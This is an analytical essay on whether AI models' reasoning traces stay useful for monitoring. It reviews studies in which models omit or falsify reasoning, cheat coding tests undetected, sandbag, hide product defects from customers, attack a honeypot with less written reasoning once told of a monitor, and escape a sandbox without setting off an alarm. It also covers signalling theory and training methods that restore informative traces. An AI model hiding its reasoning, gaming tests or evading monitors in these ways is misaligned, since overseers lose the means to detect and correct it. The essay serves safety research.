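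One difference may be trace length. Control is harder to sustain over a long trace, so training a model to reason at greater length will tend to lower its score, and training it to be brief may raise it. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Astra also had far more control than Sol in traces of the same length.

Another possible cause is what the training happens to reinforce, since a reward for results alone does not directly favour or discourage control over the trace. If a model gets better at following instructions in general, the habit may spread to its reasoning. Experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh and by Yong and colleagues showed that training can easily bring out such control. Training on text from a model that already controls its trace might have a similar effect. No experiment on Astra itself supports any of these possible mechanisms. Still, developers can no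 longer take the March result as a reason to expect that more reinforcement learning will keep control low.

OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

### AISI's measurements in December 2026

AISI revisited its forecast on 2 December. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

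According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. For earlier models tested by AISI, the figure was at most about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are, not of how long the models took. They are higher than the September figures of 30.9 and 3.6 minutes, but in both sets Astra's figure is roughly seven to nine times that of the earlier models.

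Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to. They still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words, so long tasks continue to give a monitor more chances to detect that content. AISI had no figures on how often models omit content from their traces in ordinary use.

Monitoring actions also missed some escapes. AISI told models to break out of a sandbox, an enclosed environment that restricts what a model can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught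 nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

### Hiding and not needing to write

A reasoning trace can become less informative because the model is trying to influence what a monitor believes, or because it no longer needs to write out the relevant steps. The argument that skill at being understood can serve deception applies only to the first case. A model that answers a hard question without writing any working leaves the observer with less evidence, but it isn't using its understanding of the observer to create a false belief.

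OpenAI's results suggest that the second cause accounts for most of Astra's decline in ordinary tests, since the gap came mainly from short and empty traces. The second cause also seems to explain the health questions, although the trace there was misleading. Astra's final answers to those questions mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, and a model trying to hide that opinion's influence would be unlikely to leave it out of the trace and then tell the user.

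The clearest sign of the first cause comes from a test in which OpenAI told Astra to attack a honeypot, a target planted to see whether a model will attack it. Astra rarely attacked it unprompted. When OpenAI did not mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the trace caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was present, without asking it to hide anything, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. At the highest reasoning settings, some successful attacks came with no written reasoning.

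The task was equally hard in both conditions, so a reduced need for Astra to write out its reasoning cannot explain the difference. Astra was responding to information about its observer. As in the study of hidden product defects, this may have been a habit of avoidance rather than reasoning about what the monitor would conclude. The response was also inconsistent. In the sandbagging test, mentioning the monitor made no clear difference, and Astra hid its intent only when OpenAI told it to.

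The two causes reinforce each other. Astra's attack on the honeypot could go unrecorded because Astra did not need to write about the attack to carry it out. When a task did require long written reasoning, as the secret mathematics problems did, knowing how to hide was not enough. Each step that a model learns to do without writing is another step it could deliberately leave out of its written reasoning.

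A monitor can lose much of its value even if the model never tries to deceive it. In the earlier example, where every cheat was announced, honest work was 18 times as likely to pass as a cheat. Suppose half of the cheats become easy enough to do without writing, and the monitor never catches those. Cheats then pass 52.5% of the time on average instead of 5%, and honest work is only 1.7 times as likely to pass.

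The causes need different responses. If models write less because they know of a monitor, a developer can compare their traces with and without that knowledge, and look for whatever in training taught them to react this way. That wouldn't help with a model that can finish the task without writing out its reasoning. The developer would have to examine its actions or internal activity, or use a model that still needs to write.

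### Whether to give up capability for readable reasoning

Korbak and colleagues asked developers in 2025 to consider how their decisions would affect monitorability, but did not say how much they should give up to preserve it. In AISI's May report, Taylor and colleagues went a little further, recommending that developers track and report changes, design their systems to preserve the means of oversight, and invest in other methods as a fallback.

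O'Keefe and Winter (2026) take a firmer line in *Suspicious Minds*, arguing that AI systems cannot become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise them. They wrote after a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. A readable trace is especially useful after such an incident, when investigators want to know whether the agent acted by mistake or on purpose.

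OpenAI's position is more conditional. In December 2025, it acknowledged that developers might one day have to accept a monitorability tax to use models safely in high-stakes settings. It later released Astra, a less monitorable model, arguing that it was better behaved. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes this as a seesaw, in which models may be getting safer as they get harder to monitor.

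Evidence of good behaviour partly depends on being able to read the model's reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra wrote about being in a test in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this and the short time available, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw to be substantial evidence either way. If later models stop writing down their suspicions that they are being tested, evaluators won't know how far to discount a good result.

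OpenAI has promised not to let monitoring decline further, beyond a certain limit, unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not state the limit in the system card. The promise does not require readable traces, because OpenAI would accept other methods, such as monitoring a model's internal activity. That is reasonable if those methods work, but OpenAI could keep its promise even if traces became useless.

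How much capability a developer would have to give up to stop the decline depends on its cause. Developers lose comparatively little by keeping graders away from traces. If they avoid a design that lets a model reason longer without writing, they lose whatever capability that design would have added. Forgoing better text prediction is much harder, because developers rely on it for progress in general. draganover asks all frontier developers to do as OpenAI has done and publish how their models' perplexity relates to what the models can do without a trace. Outsiders could then at least see how much monitorability was lost with each gain in capability.

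A developer that gives up capability on its own also risks losing customers to competitors, while everyone shares the benefit of safer systems. This is more a reason for common rules than for letting traces deteriorate. Such rules would need measurements that outsiders can make, and AISI's testing of Astra showed how much outsiders depend on the developer to make them. AISI intended to use summaries of Astra's reasoning for monitoring in its own cybersecurity tests, but the summaries were missing from up to 80% of the steps in long simulated runs.

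## Training models to write more informative reasoning

OpenAI still aims to keep graders from seeing reasoning traces during reinforcement learning, although it accidentally graded them in some runs. Not grading traces avoids teaching a model to hide things in them, but it doesn't restore information that a trace has already lost. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, by Anwar and colleagues, proposes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its trace is a good guide to what it does next. The reward doesn't involve a monitor, so the model receives no verdict that it could learn to evade.

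### Rewarding a trace for predicting the output

Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A weather forecast carries information about rain if rain is more likely after some forecasts than others, and none if rain is equally likely after all of them. Strouse and colleagues used mutual information to control how much Alice's steps revealed about her goal. Anwar and colleagues applied it to a model's trace and output, counting only what the trace reveals about the output beyond what the prompt already does.

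For each prompt, the model writes several traces, each followed by an output. The training procedure then uses the model itself to calculate how probable each output would have been after every one of those traces. The reward is:

reward = (1/L) × ln [P(output | its own trace) / average P(output | each trace in the group)]

L is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose the model writes four traces for a coding problem, and one of the resulting programs cheats by returning stored answers to the visible tests. That program has a probability of 0.60 after its own trace and 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 after the other three. The average is 0.20, so the program is three times as likely after its own trace as on average. The logarithm of 3 is about 1.10, so the score for a program of 10 tokens is 1.10/10, or 0.11. Real programs are longer and far less probable, but only the ratio of the probabilities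 matters.

If the trace were so vague that the program had a probability of 0.20 after each of the four traces, the reward would be zero. If the trace described a genuine solution but the program cheated, the program might have a probability of only 0.10 after that trace, against an average of 0.20, and the reward would be about −0.07. A misleading trace therefore lowers the model's reward. In the OpenAI coding experiment, by contrast, an innocent-looking trace received the same reward whether or not it was true.

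The method doesn't require developers to define misbehaviour in advance, so it could in principle help with kinds they haven't thought of. Anwar and colleagues also note that earlier attempts to reward a monitor's accuracy directly brought only limited and inconsistent gains.

The average reward could rise only because clear traces became clearer, while the vague ones that worry developers stayed vague. To prevent this, the researchers cap the reward within each group. All traces in the top quarter receive the same reward, so improving them further earns nothing extra.

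### Private codes

A trace can be highly informative without being readable. If a model always wrote an honest-looking plan before cheating and a confession before honest work, its traces would predict its outputs perfectly, just as Alice would give away her goal by always setting off towards the wrong corner. A model could also use its opening word to signal "cheat" or "don't cheat". Both patterns would earn a high reward because the model that scores the traces can decode its own code.

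The workshop paper *Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It* introduced the reward. Anwar and colleagues developed it in their February 2026 paper, where they added it to the task and monitor rewards. On the Python task, the model stopped cheating during training. It never cheated on the mathematics task, and on the Lean task it cheated less but didn't stop.

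On the equations, the reward also encouraged the model to make the monitor predict a wrong answer. In one of five runs with the smaller model, the model stopped trying to mislead the monitor and wrote out nearly every step. In three, it partly misled the monitor, for example by writing down mistakes that it then ignored when answering. In the last, the monitor could not interpret the traces, even though they had the highest mutual information of all. Writing in code did not help the model much, since its accuracy collapsed in that run, but a more capable model might use such a code better.

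The later method therefore adds a penalty. For any given trace, training compares the model's current outputs with those the original model would have produced, and subtracts more from the objective the more they differ. This penalizes the model for giving an old phrase a new meaning, so the easier way to earn the reward is to write different traces and act on them as the original model would have.

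The penalty also helps the model keep its general abilities. When the researchers left it out of an experiment on science questions, accuracy fell from 46.6% to 27.4% and the traces became almost four times as long. But the penalty discourages the model from changing what its traces mean, so if the model already had a private code when this training began, the penalty would help preserve it.

### Recovering what earlier training had lost

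Anwar and colleagues tried the method on three models whose traces had become less informative for different reasons. They first trained gpt-oss-120b to answer science questions with shorter reasoning, which cut its typical trace from 881 tokens to 261. Another model rated the traces for how complete and easy to follow they were, and the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the token reduction. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

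This is the weakest of the three results. The loss was small to begin with, and rewarding the model for writing more did about as well. The score also measures how good the reasoning looks to a reader, and in the February experiments such scores could rise while the monitor did worse.

The other two experiments measured misbehaviour directly. In one, the researchers trained a model on Python problems until it learned to cheat without the monitor detecting it. In the other, they reproduced Haskins and colleagues' model, which had read documents about a monitor and hid product defects from customers. In the table, misbehaviour means passing the visible tests with a program that fails the hidden test, or flatly denying a known defect. Good behaviour means writing a correct program or honestly disclosing the defect.

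| | Python, before | Python, after | Defects, before | Defects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Good behaviour | 11.2% | 48.6% | 17.3% | 74.6% |
| Share of misbehaviour the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| False alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% | 9.4% | 0.8% |
| Average length of trace, in tokens | 53 | 237 | 124 | 122 |

Longer traces alone do not seem to explain the improvement on the Python problems. The traces did become much longer, but when the researchers rewarded only length and matched the average length, the monitor caught just 3.9% of the cheats.

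After the new training, cheating was much less common, but the monitor still missed nearly two thirds of it. Undetected cheats fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%. A clean trace remained weak evidence that a program contained no cheat, because programs without a cheat were only about 1.5 times as likely to pass the monitor as programs with one. In the defect experiment, the same ratio rose from about 1.5 to about 14.

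According to the paper's abstract, the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability. This claim fits the defect experiment better than the other two. That experiment had only two runs, and the model ended up denying about 13% of defects in one and 36% in the other. On average, denials were least common after 500 of the 700 training steps and then became more common again, while the share that the monitor caught kept rising. This is perhaps unsurprising, since nothing in the reward favours honesty towards customers.

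### Revealing a strategy or replacing it

A model that cheats while writing innocent-looking traces can make those traces more informative in two ways. It can keep cheating and admit it in the trace, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation. Or it can switch to something else that its traces describe accurately, such as solving the problem, which they call replacement. The reward is the same for both, so which one happens depends on what the model could already do and how easily training can bring it out.

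To find out which had happened on the Python problems, the researchers had the old, cheating model write programs from the retrained model's traces. It wrote correct programs 47.6% of the time, against 12.0% after its own traces. The retrained model's rate after the same new traces was 48.2%, so almost all of the improvement in behaviour came through the traces. The old model could already solve these problems, and the new training led it to write the kind of reasoning that it already followed with real solutions. The two models also treated the same traces in nearly the same way, which suggests that the penalty worked.

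The retrained model also disclosed some of its cheating in its traces. On one problem, the old model's trace gave the correct formula, but its program returned stored answers for the two visible tests. After retraining, the model wrote a similar program but stated in its trace that it would handle only those two cases. Among cheats of the kind the old model had favoured, the monitor caught 42.4%, compared with 1.4% before, so the improvement wasn't just due to the model switching to cheats that are easier to spot.

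But the change was uneven. In a sample of cheating programs from the retrained models, the monitor caught 65 of the 88 whose traces matched what the program did, but only 6 of the 56 whose traces didn't. When asked for a function that finds the smallest number in a list, the retrained models cheated in 6 of 20 attempts, and the monitor missed all 6.

The distinction matters to a developer because replacement can make a model look better on average without making its remaining misbehaviour easier to see. Without the penalty, the model in the defect experiment stopped denying defects altogether, which was good for the customers but left no deception on which to test the monitor.

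### Whether the model could be readable only when it suits it

A trace trained in this way is a deliberate signal, selected for what a reader can learn from it. The dual-use argument therefore applies to it more directly than to a trace that has not been trained this way. During training, the reader is the model itself, and the reward favours true signals over false ones. But a model that has learned to make its plans plain might also learn to do so selectively. Anwar and colleagues require that training not make a model better at selectively concealing its reasoning, but accept that no training objective can guarantee this. A developer could also reverse the method by subtracting the reward, which would train a model to write traces that reveal as little as possible, much as Strouse and colleagues made Alice hide her goal by changing a sign.

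For their main measurement of selective readability, they gave the models from the compression experiment OpenAI's test of whether a model can follow instructions about its reasoning trace. They adjusted the scores to a common trace length because a shorter trace gives a model fewer chances to break an instruction.

| Model | Instructions followed, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.2% |
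| After training for shorter reasoning | 6.1% |
| After the new training, strict penalty | 6.0% |
| After the new training, looser penalty | 7.0% |

Training for shorter reasoning roughly doubled the score, and the new training changed it little. This is only mildly reassuring, because Yong and colleagues' retrained model could hide most of its side tasks despite a low score. The researchers also didn't report this test for the Python and defect models, which would have been more interesting because they had previously learned to conceal things.

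They leave open how well the gains would survive further training or a deliberate attempt at evasion. The defect experiment provides some evidence, since that model had read that a monitor would have it shut down and still became more open. But the test scenarios came from the same collection as the training ones, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. A model that is usually open may also still be able to hide things. Anwar and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon, which usually writes out its reasoning but can leave information out when told to.

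Even without a monitor to target, a model can still target its score. In the February paper, Anwar and colleagues told gpt-oss-120b how the reward worked and how to exploit it. The model then repeated its answer within the trace in 26% of cases, up from 4%, though only about 1% of traces contained an explicit attempt to game the score. Repeating the answer doesn't seem to explain the later results. When the researchers deleted copied passages from the Python traces, the monitor's catch rate fell only from 37.4% to 35.6%.

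### Compared with leaving traces alone

Korbak and colleagues compare ungraded traces to a network's internal activity, which training also shapes only through its effect on the result. Leaving traces ungraded helps keep candid reasoning candid, but it doesn't make misleading reasoning candid. On the February mathematics and Lean tasks, even ungraded traces became misleading.

Anwar and colleagues also applied their method to a model that nobody had deliberately made harder to monitor. They asked it for harmful material and had a monitor predict from part of the trace whether the answer would be safe. After training, the monitor's accuracy on one set of requests, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, and the traces became shorter. Much of the gain came from removing misleading plans. Among partial traces that led to a safe answer, the share containing a plan to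 give the harmful one fell from 69% to 24%. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that a different training method, which shapes how information passes through the trace, also made cheating more visible in arithmetic and code repair.

The two policies are compatible. Anwar and colleagues suggest hiding traces from graders while a model learns its tasks, then adding their own training as a separate stage. A developer who did this would have a copy of the model from before that stage and could repeat the trace-swapping test to see whether the same words still led to the same actions. So far, the training has covered single answers and short programs. Developers most want to read the traces of agents that work through many steps, but generating and scoring alternative traces for these agents would take much more computation.

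## What must hold before readable intent counts as evidence

Biologists and economists have long studied when an observer can trust a signal from a sender who might gain by misleading them. Their answers depend mainly on how far the two sides' interests agree and how much the sender loses by sending a false signal. Both vary a great deal among robot arms, planners and language models. The reward that Anwar and colleagues designed, for example, penalizes a misleading trace, but only during training.

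### Animals that read intentions

A dog that sees a rival bare its teeth can expect an attack and run before it is bitten. Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, called this mind-reading: using telltale signs to predict what another animal will do. But once dogs run from bared teeth, a dog without the strength or inclination to fight can drive others off by baring its own. Krebs and Dawkins argued that paying attention to such signs gives a manipulator "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system". They thought mind-reading was probably a common starting point for manipulation, though manipulation could also evolve without it.

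Bared teeth seem to have begun as a by-product of starting to bite. In *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?*, Beecher (2021) describes the open-mouthed threat of many mammals as a modified attack, in which the animal holds its mouth open but withholds the bite. Natural selection turned this movement into a signal by shaping it for its effect on the observer. A reasoning trace can change in the same way if training begins to reward it for its effect on a monitor.

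Krebs and Dawkins expected conflicts of interest to produce an arms race, with signals growing more extravagant as observers grew more sceptical. Where both sides gain from being understood, they expected signals to take as little effort as possible, like "conspiratorial whispers". Noble (1999) tested both predictions with game theory and simulated evolution in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*. Signals did take less effort as the two sides' interests came closer together, but no arms races appeared, because signalling evolved only when it benefited both sides. Noble's observers were free to ignore signals, and they did so when responding didn't benefit them.

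Artificial agents can learn the same defence. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, agents that could predict an observer's inferences learned to reveal less and to steer those inferences. Unlike Strouse and colleagues' Alice, these agents had not been programmed to hide anything. Observers protected themselves by partly ignoring what they saw.

### When messages cost nothing

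*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies how much a listener can learn from a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's, when the speaker can say anything without penalty. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) works through a simple version.

Suppose a contractor knows how serious a fault is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the client knows only that every value is equally likely. The client wants to spend an amount that matches the seriousness of the fault. The contractor has a small bias, b, and wants the client to spend that much more. Each loses the square of the difference between the amount spent and the amount they want.

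Suppose b is 0.1. If the client believed exact reports, a contractor who found a fault of 0.5 would report 0.6. The client would learn to subtract 0.1, the contractor would exaggerate further, and eventually the client could infer nothing about the fault from the number reported.

A vaguer message can still work. Suppose the contractor reports only whether the fault is below or above some boundary x. The client then spends the midpoint of the range, which is x/2 for a low report and (x + 1)/2 for a high one. For the contractor to report truthfully on both sides of the boundary, a fault of exactly x must leave the contractor indifferent between the two amounts:

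(x + b) − x/2 = (x + 1)/2 − (x + b)

This gives x = 1/2 − 2b, which is 0.3 when b is 0.1. The client spends 0.15 or 0.65. A contractor at the boundary would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both amounts, so nobody on either side gains by lying. The contractor's report cuts the client's average squared error from about 0.083 to 0.031.

The contractor cannot credibly say more than this, because three ranges would require a bias below 1/12 (about 0.083). As the bias grows, the boundary falls, reaching 0 at a bias of 0.25, where the client learns nothing.

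A monitored agent may have a stronger reason to mislead than the contractor does. The contractor at least wants more spent on a serious fault than on a minor one, but an agent that wants the monitor to clear it wants this whether or not it has cheated. Wolitzky notes that if a speaker always prefers the same one of two responses, the speaker's messages convey no information in any equilibrium. Such an agent's assurance that it is honest should therefore not change the monitor's opinion.

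Developers can reduce this bias by keeping the trace out of the reward, but the mathematics and Lean experiments showed that an ungraded trace can still mislead.

### When lying costs more than it gains

A signal can remain informative despite a conflict of interest if it is hard to fake. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) credits the economist Michael Spence with showing that people may take visible, costly actions to make private information credible. His best-known example is education, which Collins's *Conspicuous consumption as a handicap* compares with animal displays that handicap the animals making them.

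Suppose employers cannot see how able a worker is, and a degree raises a worker's pay by 30. Measured in the same units, the effort of earning the degree is 20 for an able worker and 40 for a less able one, so the able worker gains 10 by studying and the less able one would lose 10. Only able workers study, so employers can rely on the degree as a sign of ability. If an easier course reduces the less able worker's effort to 25, everyone studies and employers can no longer use the degree to tell the two kinds of worker apart.

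Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, proved that a similar arrangement can be stable in animals under fairly general conditions. Fromhage (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, gives the condition that additional display costs worse signallers more. Biologists still dispute Grafen's view that honesty requires waste. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2026), in *A general signalling theory*, explain honest signals by trade-offs instead of costs or handicaps. In the example of the degree, the signal would be just as informative if able workers could study for nothing, as long as the degree still cost the others more than 30, so the able workers' effort is not what keeps it honest.

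The timing of the penalty for deception also matters. With the robot arm, the penalty for a feint comes only after the observer has been fooled.

Writing a false trace takes little effort, so a model usually has a reason to avoid it only if it spoils the model's work or leads to a penalty. Suppose an agent gains 1 when a false trace succeeds and loses 4 when someone exposes it. The agent loses on average by lying once the chance of exposure exceeds 20%. But the exposure has to come from something other than the trace.

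### The cases compared

The table applies these questions to the main cases. Here, an agent "gains" whatever its planner or training scored highly, or whatever its instructions specified, which does not imply that it wanted anything.

| Case | Gain from misleading | Knowledge of the observer | Control over the signal | Cost of a false signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm that feints | Wins the bottle | A formula for how people infer goals | Can follow almost any path, but must end at its goal | A longer path, after the observer has formed a belief |
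| Route planner | Hides its destination for longer | A formula and a list of possible goals | Can choose any route that arrives | About 15% extra distance for the most efficient fully deceptive route |
| Misleading writer | Reward for a wrong solution that convinces the checker | Learned from the checker's scores | Writes the whole solution | Lost reward if the checker is unconvinced |
| Coding agent with a monitor in its reward | Keeps the reward for cheating | None supplied; training favoured text that passed | Can leave the plan out | Almost none when the cheat needs no written plan |
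| Models that read about a monitor | Avoids the shutdown described in the documents | What the monitor reads and looks for | Varies between models | Low for hiding a defect, higher for stealing credentials |
| GPT-6 Astra | Completes a task set by testers; no known gain in ordinary use | In some tests, that a monitor reads its trace | High | Low unless the task needs long written reasoning |
| Models trained to write informative traces | None in that training, which penalises misleading traces | No outside monitor in that training | Low in the one version tested | Lost reward during training, but no built-in cost afterwards |

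The robot arm has a good model of its observer and almost complete control over its movements, yet a feint takes it a fair amount of effort. The coding agent had no description of its monitor, but it could produce false traces with almost no effort. An agent's knowledge of its observer is therefore a poor guide to how much its signal counts as evidence. It matters more whether the agent could easily have sent the same signal with a different intention.

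A signal is also harder to fake when the harmful part of the task depends on the signal itself, as in the credential theft that Haskins and colleagues studied. This difficulty arose without anyone having to impose it, and nobody can guarantee that it will last.

### Where the comparison with signalling breaks down

Economists usually study equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. In equilibrium, a listener may learn nothing from a message, but the speaker cannot systematically fool them, because the listener already allows for the speaker's reasons to lie. A trained model and its monitor need not be in equilibrium, because the model's habits come from human text and past rewards, and the monitor's instructions may predate the model.

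This can work in the developer's favour. Models have written down plans to cheat even though nothing rewarded them for writing those plans down. People also revealed more than the equilibrium predicts in laboratory tests of Sobel and Crawford's model, reported in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009), although they revealed less as interests diverged.

It can also leave the developer worse off than an equilibrium would. If training has made the traces misleading and the monitor still relies on them, the monitor will be wrong, whereas a listener in equilibrium would only be uninformed.

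Another difference is that a model also uses its reasoning trace as working memory, as Korbak and colleagues point out. A model that falsifies its trace may therefore damage its own work, whereas the contractor can misreport a fault without forgetting how serious it is.

Li and colleagues (2025) tested models instructed to do badly on purpose. A monitor approved only 2–6% of their successful attempts when the models did not know about it, and 16–36% when they did and were also told to hide what they were doing. However, most of the models became less successful at doing badly when they tried to be covert, which the researchers attribute to the two goals interfering with each other. The contractor doesn't face this difficulty when lying, and a model avoids it for anything it can do without writing out its reasoning.

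### What an evaluator can tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026) proposes a theory of what an evaluator can and cannot establish. It starts from the premise that an evaluator must give the same verdict on any two inputs that look identical to it. The possible inputs therefore fall into groups, which mathematicians call a partition. The evaluator can tell one group from another but cannot tell the members of a group apart.

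Mahran's example has 20 possible solutions to a problem, each combining a final answer, a digit from 0 to 9, with either valid or flawed reasoning. A judge who reads only the final answer sorts them into ten pairs. In what Mahran calls an echo test, the judge sends a solution to a model and accepts any reply that looks the same to the judge, which here means any solution with the same final answer.

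A model that reads both the reasoning and the answer could reply to every input with a valid solution that has the right final answer, and so could a model that reads only the answer. The judge cannot tell these models apart, so passing the test shows that a model makes at least the distinctions the judge makes, but not whether it makes more. A model that misreads every 8 as a 3 has to give the same reply to two inputs that differ only in that digit, so it fails on one of them.

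If the judge treated failure as a sign that a model was hiding something, it would flag the model that misreads 8s and miss one that was concealing its ability to read the reasoning.

With a second judge who reads only the reasoning, the two judges together could tell all 20 solutions apart. A cooperative model could then prove that it reads the reasoning, but a concealing model could still reply as if it did not, and would fail in the same places as a model that really can't read it. Mahran concludes that behaviour can show that a model has an ability, but that a safety argument cannot use behaviour alone to show that a model lacks one without assuming that the model is cooperating.

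The theory gives more reason for optimism about misleading traces if the evaluator has other evidence. Suppose a coding agent controls its trace but cannot alter a log of file changes. The log shows whether the agent changed a test, but not whether it did so by mistake or on purpose. The agent can therefore pass off a deliberate change as a mistake, but if it claims to have changed nothing, anyone who compares the trace with the log can see that the claim is false.

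Mahran proves a general version of this. If the evaluator checks the sources of evidence against each other, and the agent's deception does not disturb the sources it doesn't control, an agent that controls one source can hide only those distinctions that all the others miss. The monitor in OpenAI's coding experiment had only the trace and nothing to check it against.

A second monitor doesn't help if it draws the same distinctions as the first. Asking the agent to explain itself doesn't add independent evidence either, because the agent also writes the explanation. Probes that measure a model's internal activity can add independent evidence, to the extent that the model cannot shape what they measure. Even then, a probe may find nothing because it cannot detect the difference between honest and deceptive intent.

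The theory is a limited guide to real models. It proves that a perfect imitation of a weaker model exists, but not that a given model could work out how to produce one, or would do so. It also assumes sharp distinctions, whereas real models are noisy. Its guarantee of catching a weaker model depends on testing the right pair of inputs, and testing every pair is impractical.

### What a safety argument has to show

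Developers sometimes write a safety case, a structured argument that a system won't cause a catastrophe. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) proposes one with two parts. The developer first shows that the model cannot carry out the dangerous act without its reasoning trace, then that a monitor would catch any reasoning that made the act possible. The trace can still be unfaithful to the model's thinking in some respects, such as by including irrelevant reasoning, as long as the model cannot reason its way to the dangerous act unnoticed.

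For a particular model and a particular kind of harm, the developer would therefore need evidence that:

1. The model cannot cause the harm without written reasoning about the harmful part itself.
2. It cannot disguise or leave out that reasoning, even when it is trying to.
3. The monitor catches the reasoning often enough in the setting where the model will work, and someone or something acts on its alarms in time.
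4. Later training has not changed any of this.

The natural way to test whether a model has dangerous abilities without writing a trace is to stop it from writing one and see whether it fails. Schulz warns that this can overestimate the model if it reasons in its answer instead, or underestimate it if it can do useful work while producing meaningless filler text. The model might also fail on purpose. Mahran's result makes this problem hard to escape, because unless the model was really trying, its failures can't support the claim that it lacks an ability. OpenAI has said that it probably could not reliably catch Astra doing badly on purpose.

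The first condition specifies the harmful part of the task because a model may need its trace for the rest of the task and still handle the harmful part without writing about it. Bürger and colleagues distinguished four levels of necessity and found monitoring failures at the lower three. A safety argument therefore needs the highest level, at which the model has to spend many consecutive steps mainly on the subject being monitored.

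Even at the highest level, they only expect traces to become monitorable, and they make exceptions for models that have been under direct pressure on their traces, have strong control over them or write unreadable reasoning. Their measurements apply to collections of traces and cannot establish whether a given factor influenced any single answer. An investigator reading a trace after an incident therefore cannot use a good score to certify that trace.

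How well a monitor must perform depends on what it is used for. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests using measured performance to decide how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs. Suppose a model could carry out 10% of some class of harmful acts without revealing anything in writing, and the monitor misses 5% of the rest. Then 14.5% of the acts would go unnoticed (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05). Reducing the monitor's miss rate to 1% would lower this only to 10.9%. With the original monitor, adding a check on actions that caught half of the unnoticed acts would lower it to about 7%.

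For a physical agent, the equivalent claim is that it could not have made this movement and then gone somewhere else. A known battery limit or deadline can support that claim. If engineers have written a robot's objective as a formula, an inspector can read it, which gives better evidence of honest intent than any number of legible reaches. Nobody can yet read a large language model's objective this way.

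### Checks that do not rely on the agent's account

Economists distinguish messages that a speaker can falsify without penalty from verifiable information, which a speaker can withhold but cannot falsify. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes these as the two main approaches to direct communication. Much of the best evidence about agents is verifiable. OpenAI's researchers restored the original tests and ran the code again, and Zhou and Tao ran programs on tests that the model had never seen, so neither check depended on the trace being true.

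Such checks establish what an agent did, but often not why. A log may show that a test changed, but not whether the change was deliberate. It can help to compare how the agent behaves when it has learned about a monitor with how it behaves when it has not, as it did with Astra. This works only if the agent cannot tell that it is still being tested in the second case.

Another option is to alter the model, which Mahran's result doesn't cover because it concerns a model that stays the same. Tice and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the numbers inside language models. Models that were doing their best got worse. When models were told to do badly, some amount of noise improved their scores in all 17 combinations of model and test, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the underlying ability. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate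 a much weaker one unless they received a password, and found that further training on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability. Methods like these would strengthen a claim that a model cannot do a task without its trace, but they wouldn't prove it, because on a harder task noise may damage the ability before it disrupts the concealment.

Another possibility is to question two agents separately. Wolitzky describes a result in which two informed speakers both tell the truth because the listener will respond to any disagreement in a way that both dislike. The result depends on the speakers not coordinating. Two copies of one model might produce the same false account without ever communicating, so a model with different training would be a better choice for the second agent.

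Comparing a model's trace with its final answer is easier but provides weaker evidence, because the model writes both. Young recommends flagging any difference between them as a possible omission. This would miss an influence that neither mentions, and Young suggests that detecting one may require monitoring the model's internal activity.

### The best case for relying on readable reasoning

Admissions are more credible than assurances. Wolitzky notes that a speaker who wants to seem better than they are can credibly confess to being the worst type, since nobody with something better to report would want to say so. Similarly, a trace that contains a plan to rewrite the tests is worth acting on, because the agent usually has nothing to gain by inventing it. A developer can therefore treat admissions as strong evidence and give clean traces much less weight.

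Those admissions often appear only in the trace. In Young's experiments, when the trace acknowledged the misleading hint, the final answer left it out 55.4% of the time. A developer who stopped reading traces because some are misleading would lose this evidence and gain nothing, unless they had been treating the absence of an admission as proof of good behaviour.

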